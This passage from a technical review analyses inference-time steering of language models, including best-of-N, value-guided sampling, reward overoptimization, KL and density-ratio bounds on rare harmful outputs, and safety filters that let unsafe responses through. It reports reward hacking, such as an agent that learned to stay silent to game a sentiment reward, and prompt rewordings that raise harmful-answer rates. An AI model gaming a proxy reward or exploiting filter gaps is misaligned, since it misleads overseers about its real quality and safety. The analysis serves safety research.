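In the experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first finished response, so the theorems don't strictly apply. One experiment uses a small language model trained on strings of balanced brackets, 80% of them square. The model must complete a string that begins with 16 round brackets, which it rarely does correctly. The table shows results for 3,000 completions per method, using a trained value network and no exact final reward.

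| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token steering | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each block of 4 tokens | 92.4% | 25 | 544 |

Picking the best candidate each time can match or exceed VGB's accuracy, but it produces far fewer distinct answers. VGB keeps the variety of token-by-token steering and makes far fewer mistakes, but takes 23 times as many steps. The momentum version makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. It is much faster, but in a separate test its distribution was no closer to the target than token-by-token steering's.

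That test used 12 difficult prefixes and an exact final reward, so every method returned only correct completions. Rohatgi and colleagues compared the positions of opening brackets in these completions with those in exact samples. VGB had a smaller error than token-by-token steering for all 12 prefixes, with an average of 0.25 against 0.39 when calculated from their figures. On these short strings, VGB took 416 steps on average, only about a third fewer than the 604 for rejection sampling on whole responses, which has no systematic error. The argument for VGB depends on longer responses, where the number of steps rejection sampling needs can grow exponentially.

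In the code experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a valid test case for a Python function that appends an item to a list. With an exact final reward, both methods again returned only valid answers. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, versus 92.2 for token-by-token steering, a difference of about two standard errors. The methods were about equal in the types of objects they used, and 37% of each method's answers were distinct. These results show a modest benefit on 32-token responses from a small model.

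VGB's advantage in the code task also depended on the value network's input. VGB produced more valid answers than token-by-token steering when the network averaged the model's hidden states over the whole response, but not when the network used only the latest hidden state.

### What practical shortcuts give up

With an exact final reward, these samplers can still sample correctly when intermediate values are wrong, but they need more computation. None of them corrects a wrong reward. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and VGB sample correctly only if the value estimate is never zero for a prefix that can lead to a response in the target, since otherwise neither method could reach that response. They also need enough particles or steps, and the number depends on the size of the value errors, which the developer usually doesn't know.

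To see what happens when the sampler stops too soon, suppose a response starts with A or B, and each has only one continuation. The two should be equally likely, but the estimate for A is twice what it should be. The final reward is exact.

| Sampler | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Token-by-token steering | 67% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo with 2 particles | 63% |
| VGB, stopped at the first finished response | 57% |
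| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo in the limit of many particles | 50% |
| VGB in the limit of many steps | 50% |
| Rejection sampling on whole responses | 50% |

The second and third samplers use the exact reward but correct only part of the error. VGB stops early more often after B because the inflated estimate for A makes the walk delete A more often. That offsets some of the initial bias toward A.

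Another shortcut avoids scoring every token in a large vocabulary. In the code experiment, VGB considered only 32 tokens drawn from the reference model at each step, which only approximates the correct move probabilities. Restricting a decoder to the k most likely tokens is a more serious change, because the decoder then cannot produce a response that needs a token outside that list, no matter how long it runs. Both kinds of shortcut are common in practice. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compares samplers for sharpening a model's distribution, including one that scores only the top-k tokens and one that uses 8 to 32 particles, for responses of up to 3,072 tokens.

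## When the reward is wrong

The samplers in the previous section can correct a bad value estimate but not a wrong reward. The reward is usually a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, a reward model's score may stand in for correct or harmless advice. If the proxy is wrong, then even with perfect sampling, the optimality results so far hold only for the proxy.

### Following the proxy too far

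Suppose that in the lamp example the scores of 0 for "Try again later" and 1 for "Call the shop" are right, but the score for "Try the fuse" should be −1 instead of 3.

| Model | Probability of "Try the fuse" | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Tilted, beta = 2 | 4% | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Tilted, beta = 1 | 15% | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Tilted, beta = 0.5 | 72% | 2.28 | −0.60 |

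Weak steering helps a little because it moves probability from "Try again later" to "Call the shop". Stronger steering does harm because it moves most of the probability to the overrated reply. The average proxy reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the harm.

With lambda = 1/beta, the average proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its variance. The same differentiation gives the rate for the true reward:

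d(average true reward)/d(lambda) = covariance of the true reward and the proxy

Here the covariance is taken under the tilted distribution. In the lamp example it starts positive, reaches zero at a beta of about 2.2, and stays negative after that. So if a proxy tracks quality across the reference model's ordinary responses, only the first small step of steering is guaranteed to help.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall, which researchers now call overoptimization or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimates the item's value. Similarly, the response with the highest proxy score is often one whose score overstates its quality.

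Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded, nonnegative true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as steering gets stronger, both for best-of-N and for tilted distributions. This claim is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of the proxy and for those above the 99.999th, and 0 for all others. The best-of-N average then rises from 0.10 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 100, falls to 0.10 at N = 10,000, and rises again to almost 1 at N = 1,000,000. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rises.

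In that case a developer can look for the peak with HedgeTune, the paper's tuning method, which uses a calibration sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues treated an established reward model as the true reward and trained small proxies on its preferences. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning the steering strength kept the true reward at its peak where overoptimization occurred, but the best choice was not to steer when a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout.

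Best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-N with a random N, also overoptimized the proxy in tests. When the reward is a response's percentile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. Following the optimal tradeoff for the proxy almost exactly therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward an algorithm can guarantee if it sees only the proxy. In their framework, an algorithm can draw responses from the reference model and look up each one's probability and proxy reward. The answer depends on two quantities:

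- The reward error, ε², is the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference model's responses.
- The coverage coefficient, C, belongs to a policy that the developer would like to match. It is the average density ratio over that policy's own responses, so a high number means poor coverage. If good responses make up 1% of the reference model's output, the policy that produces only those, in the same proportions, has C = 100.

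The loss is the true reward of the desired policy minus that of the algorithm. This differs from the regret in earlier sections, which measured a shortfall in the KL-regularized proxy objective. Huang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, and every C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a problem with

loss ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

A small example shows why computation can't help. Suppose the reference model produces two unusual kinds of response, each 1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for one kind and 0 for the other, but the proxy gives both 0.5. It correctly gives everything else 0. The algorithm gets the same scores whichever kind is good, so in one of the two cases it returns a good response at most half the time and loses at least 0.5. Yet ε² is 0.005, which is a typical error of 0.07. With C = 100, the general bound gives a loss of at least 0.18.

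The bound describes the worst case, and a proxy whose errors fall on unimportant responses can do much better. A related inequality limits the damage from above. For any steered policy,

average size of the error ≤ √(that policy's own C · ε²)

Steering is therefore safe from reward error as long as it keeps its own coverage coefficient low.

### Why best-of-N improves and then degrades

The coverage coefficient of best-of-N is at most N. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues bound its loss, apart from constants and a logarithm, by

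C/N + √(N · ε²)

The C/N term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The √(N · ε²) term grows because more draws also include more responses that the proxy overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum falls from 0.67 at N = 16 to 0.19 near N = 160, then rises to about 1 at N = 10,000.

Even with the best N, the guaranteed loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't achieve a faster rate in general. Making the reward model ten times as accurate therefore reduces the guaranteed loss by a factor of only about 4.6. The difficulty is that N controls both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the proxy.

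Best-of-N is close to optimal when the desired policy's largest density ratio is close to its average. This holds for tasks with right and wrong answers, where the desired policy raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor.

### A chi-squared penalty instead of KL

InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, replaces the KL penalty with beta times the chi-squared divergence. In their definition this divergence is (C − 1)/2, where C is the steered policy's own coverage coefficient, so the penalty acts directly on the quantity that limits the damage. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

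steered(response) = p(response) · max(0, (reward − cutoff)/beta)

where the cutoff makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and responses below the cutoff get none.

In the lamp example with beta = 0.5, the chi-squared penalty gives a cutoff of −0.38 and weights of 0.76, 2.76 and 6.76 for the three replies. "Try the fuse" then has a probability of 7%, compared with 72% under the KL penalty. If that reply's true reward is −1, the chi-squared policy averages a true reward of 0.18. With the best beta for each penalty, the average is 0.50 for chi-squared and 0.095 for KL. But if the proxy is right and the fuse advice deserves a 3, the chi-squared policy would average only 0.45 at beta = 0.5, compared with 2.28 for the KL policy.

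The algorithm has two steps:

1. Draw N responses and find the cutoff that makes their average weight equal to 1.
2. Draw up to N more, accept each with probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one further draw.

The number of draws required grows roughly as the maximum reward divided by beta. For a maximum reward of 1 and beta = 0.1, the density ratio is at most 11, while under the KL-tilted distribution it can reach 22,000.

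Huang and colleagues prove that with beta near ε/√C, the loss matches their lower bound up to a constant. Several of them had shown earlier that in some cases no beta gives the KL-tilted distribution this guarantee. The guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, so extra computation is safe once beta is set. But beta is hard to set because the developer usually knows neither ε nor C.

### How much pessimism helps in practice

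Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and repeatedly drew subsets from them. They used four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters as proxies and correctness as the true reward. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy as a percentage of the reference model's accuracy, for the weakest and strongest reward models at N = 8,192.

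| Reference model | Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST, 1.4 billion | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO-RM, 8 billion | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| Mistral-7B | OASST, 1.4 billion | +4.2% | −12.1% |
| Mistral-7B | ARMO-RM, 8 billion | +53.2% | +63.7% |

Pessimism prevented the harm from the weak reward model but gave up some of the benefit of the strong one. Across all the tasks, many differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best beta for it but fixed N for best-of-N. They report that best-of-N performs about as well as pessimism when N is well chosen, which their theory predicts for tasks with right and wrong answers.

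### Heavy-tailed errors

A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee a low coverage coefficient. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how serious this problem can be by modeling the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and studying how the error's tail affects steering. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

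Suppose the reward's error is independent of quality and exceeds t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1. One response in 100 million then has an error above 10,000. If steering raises these responses to 1% of the model's output and otherwise leaves relative probabilities unchanged, their probability grows by a factor of a million, which adds 0.01 · ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.138 nats to the KL divergence. The slightly lower probability of all other responses subtracts 0.010, so the divergence is about 0.13 nats.

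The average proxy reward rises by about 200, because 1% of responses now have errors above 10,000, and such errors average 20,000. Average quality doesn't change. The policy's coverage coefficient is about 10,000, so the chi-squared divergence is about 5,000.

Going further into the tail takes even less KL divergence. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to 0.01% also adds about 200 to the proxy reward, but takes only 0.002 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, any target for the average proxy reward and any limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

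In this example, Z, the average of exp(reward/beta), is infinite at every beta, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist and the KL-regularized objective has no maximum. The theorem therefore shows that useless policies can score extremely well, but not that a particular decoder or training run will find one.

### Light-tailed errors

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues conclude that average quality grows without limit as beta approaches zero if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. Under independence, exp((quality + error)/beta) factors into exp(quality/beta) and exp(error/beta), so tilting acts on quality and error separately. Some of the KL budget goes to increasing error, but average quality still improves.

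If quality and error are normally distributed with standard deviations σ_quality and σ_error, tilting raises average quality by σ_quality²/beta and the average proxy reward by (σ_quality² + σ_error²)/beta. When the two standard deviations are equal, the gain in quality is half the gain in proxy reward at every beta. Tilting works at every beta only if the tails are thinner than exponential. If errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, Z becomes infinite once beta falls to 1.

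Whether the error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In a counterexample from the paper, quality is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But selecting for an ever higher proxy reward favors mediocre responses with large positive errors, so average quality levels off. The limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better of these responses need a smaller error to reach the same proxy reward.

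### What finite text and bounded rewards change

A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses. If their rewards are finite, the reward has a maximum, and the tilted distribution exists at every beta. A reward with a maximum is not, strictly speaking, heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to its maximum. If the errors in the example above were capped at ten million, moving 1% of probability onto errors above 10,000 would raise the KL divergence and the average reward by almost the same amounts as without the cap.

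A low limit on the reward restricts how much probability overrated responses can gain. When rewards lie between 0 and B, the earlier cap of exp(B/beta) on density ratios keeps the KL divergence at or below B/beta. With B = 1 and beta = 0.1, a group of overrated responses with a reference probability of one in 100 million can reach a probability of at most about 0.02%. At beta = 0.05, the cap is about 485 million, which is too high to rule out such responses receiving most of the probability.

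Limiting the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward is capped in both directions. The agent has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

Wang and colleagues, who recommend two-valued rewards, add that the user's true utility is a poor choice of reward under a KL penalty. In their example, the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Steering with those values at beta = 1 produces the neutral answer 23% of the time. Exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3 raise this to 69% and the user's average utility from 1.23 to 1.69. Lowering beta to 1/3 would have the same effect when there are only two answers, but with more answers, reshaping the reward can produce distributions of answers that no single beta can.

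### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, which is consistent with light tails. The only ambiguous case was Starling on random tokens, which matters less because no sensible reference model would generate such sequences.

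The best token sequence found in a search for unusually high Starling rewards scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and Llama would almost never write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and add about 0.02 to the average reward, so these sequences are useless for the kind of exploit in the heavy-tail example.

This is good evidence that the two models don't have catastrophic errors that are easy to find, but it's weaker evidence about the far tail. A sample of 16,000 texts reveals little about responses that occur once in 100 million, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light tails also don't explain the overoptimization that researchers observe. Kwa and colleagues suspect it comes from dependence between error and quality, as when features that the proxy scores too highly also make responses worse.

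### Adjusting the penalty to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right penalty depends on how the proxy's scores are distributed for each prompt. They use the Tsallis divergence, a family that includes KL at order 1 and chi-squared at order 2. At order α, a response's weight is

(1 + (α − 1) · reward/beta)^(1/(α − 1))

At beta = 0.1, a response with a reward of 1 gets 22,000 times the weight of one with a reward of 0 at order 1, 36 times at order 1.5, and 11 times at order 2.

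The method measures how closely the top scores cluster near the maximum and sets the order α accordingly. If high scores are rare, it sets α near 1, because only strong weighting will pick them out. If many responses score near the maximum, it moves α toward 2, because strong weighting would then gain little and make the proxy's errors more harmful.

Hsu and colleagues compared Best-of-Tails with Best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and a set of open-ended instructions, with up to 1,024 draws. As the number of draws grew, Best-of-N's true reward often rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's leveled off early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true reward than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline. The tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 draws, and the formula that turns it into α is a heuristic.

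Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score near the maximum, whereas Kwa and colleagues worry about a few responses with enormous reward errors. If those rewards were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, very few responses would score near the maximum. Best-of-Tails would then classify the tail as light and steer aggressively, even though the distribution of scores doesn't show whether the high ones are accurate.

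### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that a penalty on the whole distribution treats all unusual responses alike, including unusually good ones. Their method, caution, instead adjusts the score of each response. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A response with a large prediction error is probably unlike the training data, so the method lowers its reward in proportion to the error. It then applies best-of-N using the adjusted rewards.

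The table shows accuracy with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, first at the best N and then at N = 512. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K questions.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
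| Caution alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline. But on the two benchmarks the predictor wasn't trained on, choosing the most typical response regardless of reward worked better than combining typicality with reward. The reward model was evidently a poor guide there, so those results are weak evidence of how caution would work with a useful reward model. The method also can't detect errors that the reward model makes on familiar-looking responses.

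### When the safety filter is wrong too

Many systems first discard responses that a safety classifier rejects, then return the remaining response with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how errors in the classifier and the reward model can combine. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. Best-of-N then returns an unsafe response 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. The classifier and the reward model can still have small average errors, because they are wrong about only 1% of responses.

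In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard filtered the responses, the reward model Beaver ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier labeled the top-ranked response as safe or unsafe. As the number of responses sampled per prompt, N, rose from 1 to 256, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. For most of the unsafe choices, a safe response was available but Beaver scored it lower.

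Replacing Beaver with the Skywork reward model reversed the trend. With the same responses and filter, the unsafe share fell to 6.8% at N = 256. A version with a chi-squared penalty did worse than plain best-of-N, at 8.7%, because it relied less on Skywork's ranking, which happened to favor safe responses. Wachi and colleagues prove that such a penalty limits how far selection can amplify the filter's mistakes at any N, but it can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has let through.

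## What closeness to the reference model says about rare harmful outputs

How much protection a steered model gains by staying close to a safe reference model depends on how the developer measures closeness. A small KL divergence still permits a large increase in rare harm. A limit on density ratios, which compare the two models' probabilities for each response, gives much stronger protection.

### How much harm a KL budget permits

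Suppose the reference model produces a harmful response with probability p, the steered model does so with probability a, and the steered model's KL divergence from the reference model is at most k nats. If we record only whether each response is harmful, we discard information, which can't increase a KL divergence. Therefore

k ≥ a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

The right side is at least a · ln(1/p) minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. That entropy is never more than ln 2, so

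a ≤ (k + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

For p = one in a million, ln(1/p) is about 13.8. A budget of 3.17 nats limits the probability of a harmful response to 28%, and solving the first inequality numerically gives a tighter limit of 27%. A steered model can reach 27% by multiplying the probability of every harmful response by one factor and that of every harmless response by another. With 13.8 nats it can produce harm every time, because the reference model conditioned on harm has a divergence of exactly ln(1/p) from the original reference model.

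| KL budget | Highest probability of harm, p = one in a million | Highest probability of harm, p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 3.17 nats | 27% | 18% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% | 70% |

Making harm a thousand times rarer in the reference model barely lowers these limits, because they depend on p only through its logarithm. Kwa and colleagues note that when a is small but much larger than p, the divergence is roughly a · ln(a/p). This is also why a policy could exploit the heavy-tailed reward errors in the previous section with so little divergence.

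In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) use a simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in any event's probability to √(k/2). At 0.01 nats, the limit is about 7 percentage points, which is much looser than the table's bounds but doesn't require knowing p. They note that such a bound applies only to the prompts and context for which the divergence was measured.

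One of their training runs illustrates both problems. They fine-tuned a small reasoning model with a KL penalty and a safety prompt in its context, and the logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Over responses of about 790 tokens, that rate adds up to 1.5 nats, enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 14%. The divergence was also measured with the safety prompt in context, while users would talk to the model without one. In this case the rate of unsafe responses without the prompt hardly changed, but the small logged divergence couldn't have guaranteed that.

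### Density ratios give a much stronger bound

Suppose instead that steering never multiplies the probability of any response by more than M. Adding up the harmful responses gives

a ≤ M · p

Best-of-N satisfies this with M = N. It can return a harmful response only if at least one of its N draws is harmful, which has probability at most N · p. Best-of-64 therefore can't raise a one-in-a-million harm above 64 in a million, even if the reward model scores harmful responses higher. Its KL divergence can still be as high as 3.17 nats, the same budget that allowed the 27% harm rate above. KL divergence is an average log ratio, so it can be small even when the ratio is enormous on a few responses. In best-of-64 no log ratio exceeds ln 64 ≈ 4.2, while the policy that reaches 27% has a log ratio of 12.5 on every harmful response.

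For exact tilting with rewards between 0 and R, M is the earlier cap of exp(R/beta). With R = 1 and beta = 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most 2.7 in a million. At beta = 0.1 the limit is 2.2%, which is no longer reassuring but is still far below the 76% that a KL divergence of 10 nats would allow. This bound requires exact tilting. A token-by-token decoder with inaccurate values between 0 and 1 might multiply the probability of every token by as much as exp(1/beta), which at beta = 1 compounds to a factor of almost 500 million over twenty tokens.

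Work on copyright uses both kinds of bound. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a model with a "safe" one trained without access to a particular work. If the density ratio is at most 2^k, the model can reproduce the work at most 2^k times as often as the safe one. The paper also offers KL divergence as an alternative measure, which *Anchored Decoding* (2026) mainly uses. This later method combines a safe model trained on permissively licensed text with a more capable but riskier model, and limits the total KL divergence from the safe one.

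These two measures differ greatly for long passages. If the safe model gives a 100-token passage a probability of exp(−200), a KL budget of 20 nats can't by itself stop the passage from appearing in a tenth of responses. A density-ratio limit of exp(20) would cap its probability at exp(−180), which is effectively zero. But *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models satisfying the density-ratio limit can still enable verbatim copying.

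### What a penalty on harm achieves

Steering can also reduce harm. Suppose harmful responses have a reward of −c and all others have a reward of 0. The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a harmful response by exp(−c/beta). Reducing those odds from one in a thousand to one in a billion requires c/beta to be about 13.8.

This change has a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats, because it removes a thousandth of the reference model's probability and barely changes the rest. Another change with the same divergence could raise the probability of a different harm from one in a million to one in 4,400. The size of the divergence therefore does not show whether steering has made the model safer or more dangerous.

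The calculation assumes that only harm affects the reward. If harmful answers also score one point higher for helpfulness and beta is 0.1, the extra point multiplies their odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. Combined with a penalty that would otherwise divide the odds by a million, this leaves them only about 45 times lower.

It also assumes exact sampling. In the example, the unsteered model's divergence from the tilted distribution is 0.0128 nats, so by the regret identity a decoder can come within 0.0128 · beta of the optimal objective without removing any of the harm. A developer who needs a harmful-output rate of one in a billion can't verify it by checking that the decoder nearly maximizes the objective.

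Finally, the penalty works only on the harm that a detector finds. If the detector misses 1% of harmful responses, the odds of harm are multiplied by

0.01 + 0.99 · exp(−c/beta)

which never falls below 0.01. Starting from one in a thousand, no penalty can bring harm below about one in 100,000. At c/beta = 13.8, the actual rate is 10,000 times the intended one in a billion. Almost all the remaining harm is of the kind that the detector misses, so measuring the steered model with the same detector would give a rate of about one in a billion and suggest that the penalty had worked. Reaching the target would require a miss rate below one in a million.

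Current automated judges are probably far from that. When Latif and colleagues had three language models judge the same responses, Claude Haiku marked about 23% as unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. If Haiku was right, Opus missed at least half of the unsafe responses. But Haiku may have been too strict, since many of the responses that only Haiku flagged were borderline. Each judge scored the same response very consistently when rerun, so repeating a judgment would not have exposed the disagreement.

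### Why desirability is optimistic about disasters

The next-token rule treats a small chance of disaster as almost harmless. Suppose 1% of the reference model's completions of a prefix end in a disaster with reward −c, and the rest have a reward of 0. The prefix's desirability is

z = 0.99 + 0.01 · exp(−c/beta)

The prefix's desirability would be 1 without the chance of disaster, so that chance lowers it by at most 1%, whether the disaster is a rude remark or a deleted database.

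This is correct when the decoder steers every later token with exact values, as the theory assumes. At c/beta = 13.8, steering reduces the chance of disaster after this prefix from 1% to about one in 100 million. Entering the prefix is then safe, and avoiding it would only add to the KL divergence.

This optimism is dangerous when later steering fails. The decoder may leave some tokens unsteered to save computation, or an unsteered model may finish the text. The value network may also be inaccurate on the dangerous branch, since 500 sampled completions of this prefix would contain only about five disasters. If later steering does nothing, disaster still follows the prefix 1% of the time, and the decoder has done almost nothing to avoid the prefix. Naive conditioning made a similar mistake about tools and users, whose outputs the decoder never controls.

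The expected-reward value penalizes the prefix more heavily. It deducts 0.01 · c for the possible disaster, so a disaster of size c = 1,000 · beta divides the prefix's weight by about 22,000. This value assumes no later steering, so it may be a better guide to safety when that steering is unreliable.

### Closeness to an imitator of a trusted person

The argument from closeness also requires a trustworthy reference model. A developer may trust a reference model because it imitates people who would never do certain things. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that keeping a model close to such an imitator doesn't keep it close to the people being imitated.

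Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes a harmful action, and a model that otherwise imitates the person perfectly takes it once in a million times. The person's divergence from the model is about a millionth of a nat, so the model is an excellent imitator by the usual training standard. But the model's divergence from the person is infinite. Predictive training penalizes a model for giving too little probability to what people do, but it hardly penalizes a small probability on things they never do, and steering can then amplify that probability.

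Their main theorem describes how much amplification is possible when the reference model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator considers every computable explanation of the person's behavior and gives an explanation that takes n bits to write as a program a prior weight of 2^(−n). The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person, and add an instruction to pursue reward almost optimally once a certain event has happened.
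2. If the event has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of past data favors one over the other.
3. The modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy.
4. After the event, a controller can switch to the reward-seeking behavior for a total divergence of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69 · Δ nats, however long it then continues.

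More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem implies danger only if nearly maximal reward is harmful, the controller can find a policy that achieves it, and a simple new event occurs. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators. The size of Δ matters too, and nobody has measured it. A total limit of 20 nats is only 29 bits, very little for a program that searches for good policies. A limit of 0.01 nats per token is less restrictive in a long interaction, since it permits 144 bits over 10,000 tokens.

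Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation of up to 256 tokens. Mixtral played the student and served as the reference model. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent's total KL divergence couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence was a reliable strategy. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so they added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo rated transcripts from the unsteered model above those from the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons. Longer conversations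 with the same total budget had lower divergence per token, but empty replies were at least as frequent.

The experiment supports the claim that a controller can redirect an imitator to a simple pattern with a mostly one-time increase in KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that reward-maximizing policies are simple in general. They didn't measure whether the agent was further from human conversation than from Mixtral, but they reasonably suspect it was, because it seems implausible that a teacher would stay silent in even one of 22,000 real conversations.

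Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible explanation of the person, and it asks for help with whatever probability remains. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any model's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. The cubed probability of asking for help has a finite sum over time, so requests eventually become rare. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behavior may also limit how capable the agent becomes.

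### Measuring rare harm by tilting toward it

A density-ratio bound requires only the reference model's probability of harm, which a developer can try to measure. The reference model doesn't have to resemble a trusted person. Very low probabilities matter for widely used models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) points out that ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a harm with a one-in-a-million probability per message would occur about 2,500 times a day, and under best-of-64 the bound would allow up to 160,000.

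Ordinary sampling would need about a million responses to find one such case. Importance sampling instead draws from a proposal that produces harm more often, and corrects for this by weighting each response by a probability ratio, as sequential Monte Carlo does. The average weight, counting harmless responses as zero, is an unbiased estimate of p. The best proposal is the reference model conditioned on harm.

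In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built proposals by steering a model's activations toward harmful answers. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that safety-tuned models commonly have a small chance of answering harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 random samples.

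These probabilities depend heavily on the prompt's wording. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer. An innocuous rewording by another model raised that to 19%. Best-of-64 could raise the probability of harm to at most 0.006% for the original question, but the bound for the reworded one exceeds 100%. A developer who measures p on one prompt therefore can't assume that the guarantee covers a paraphrase.

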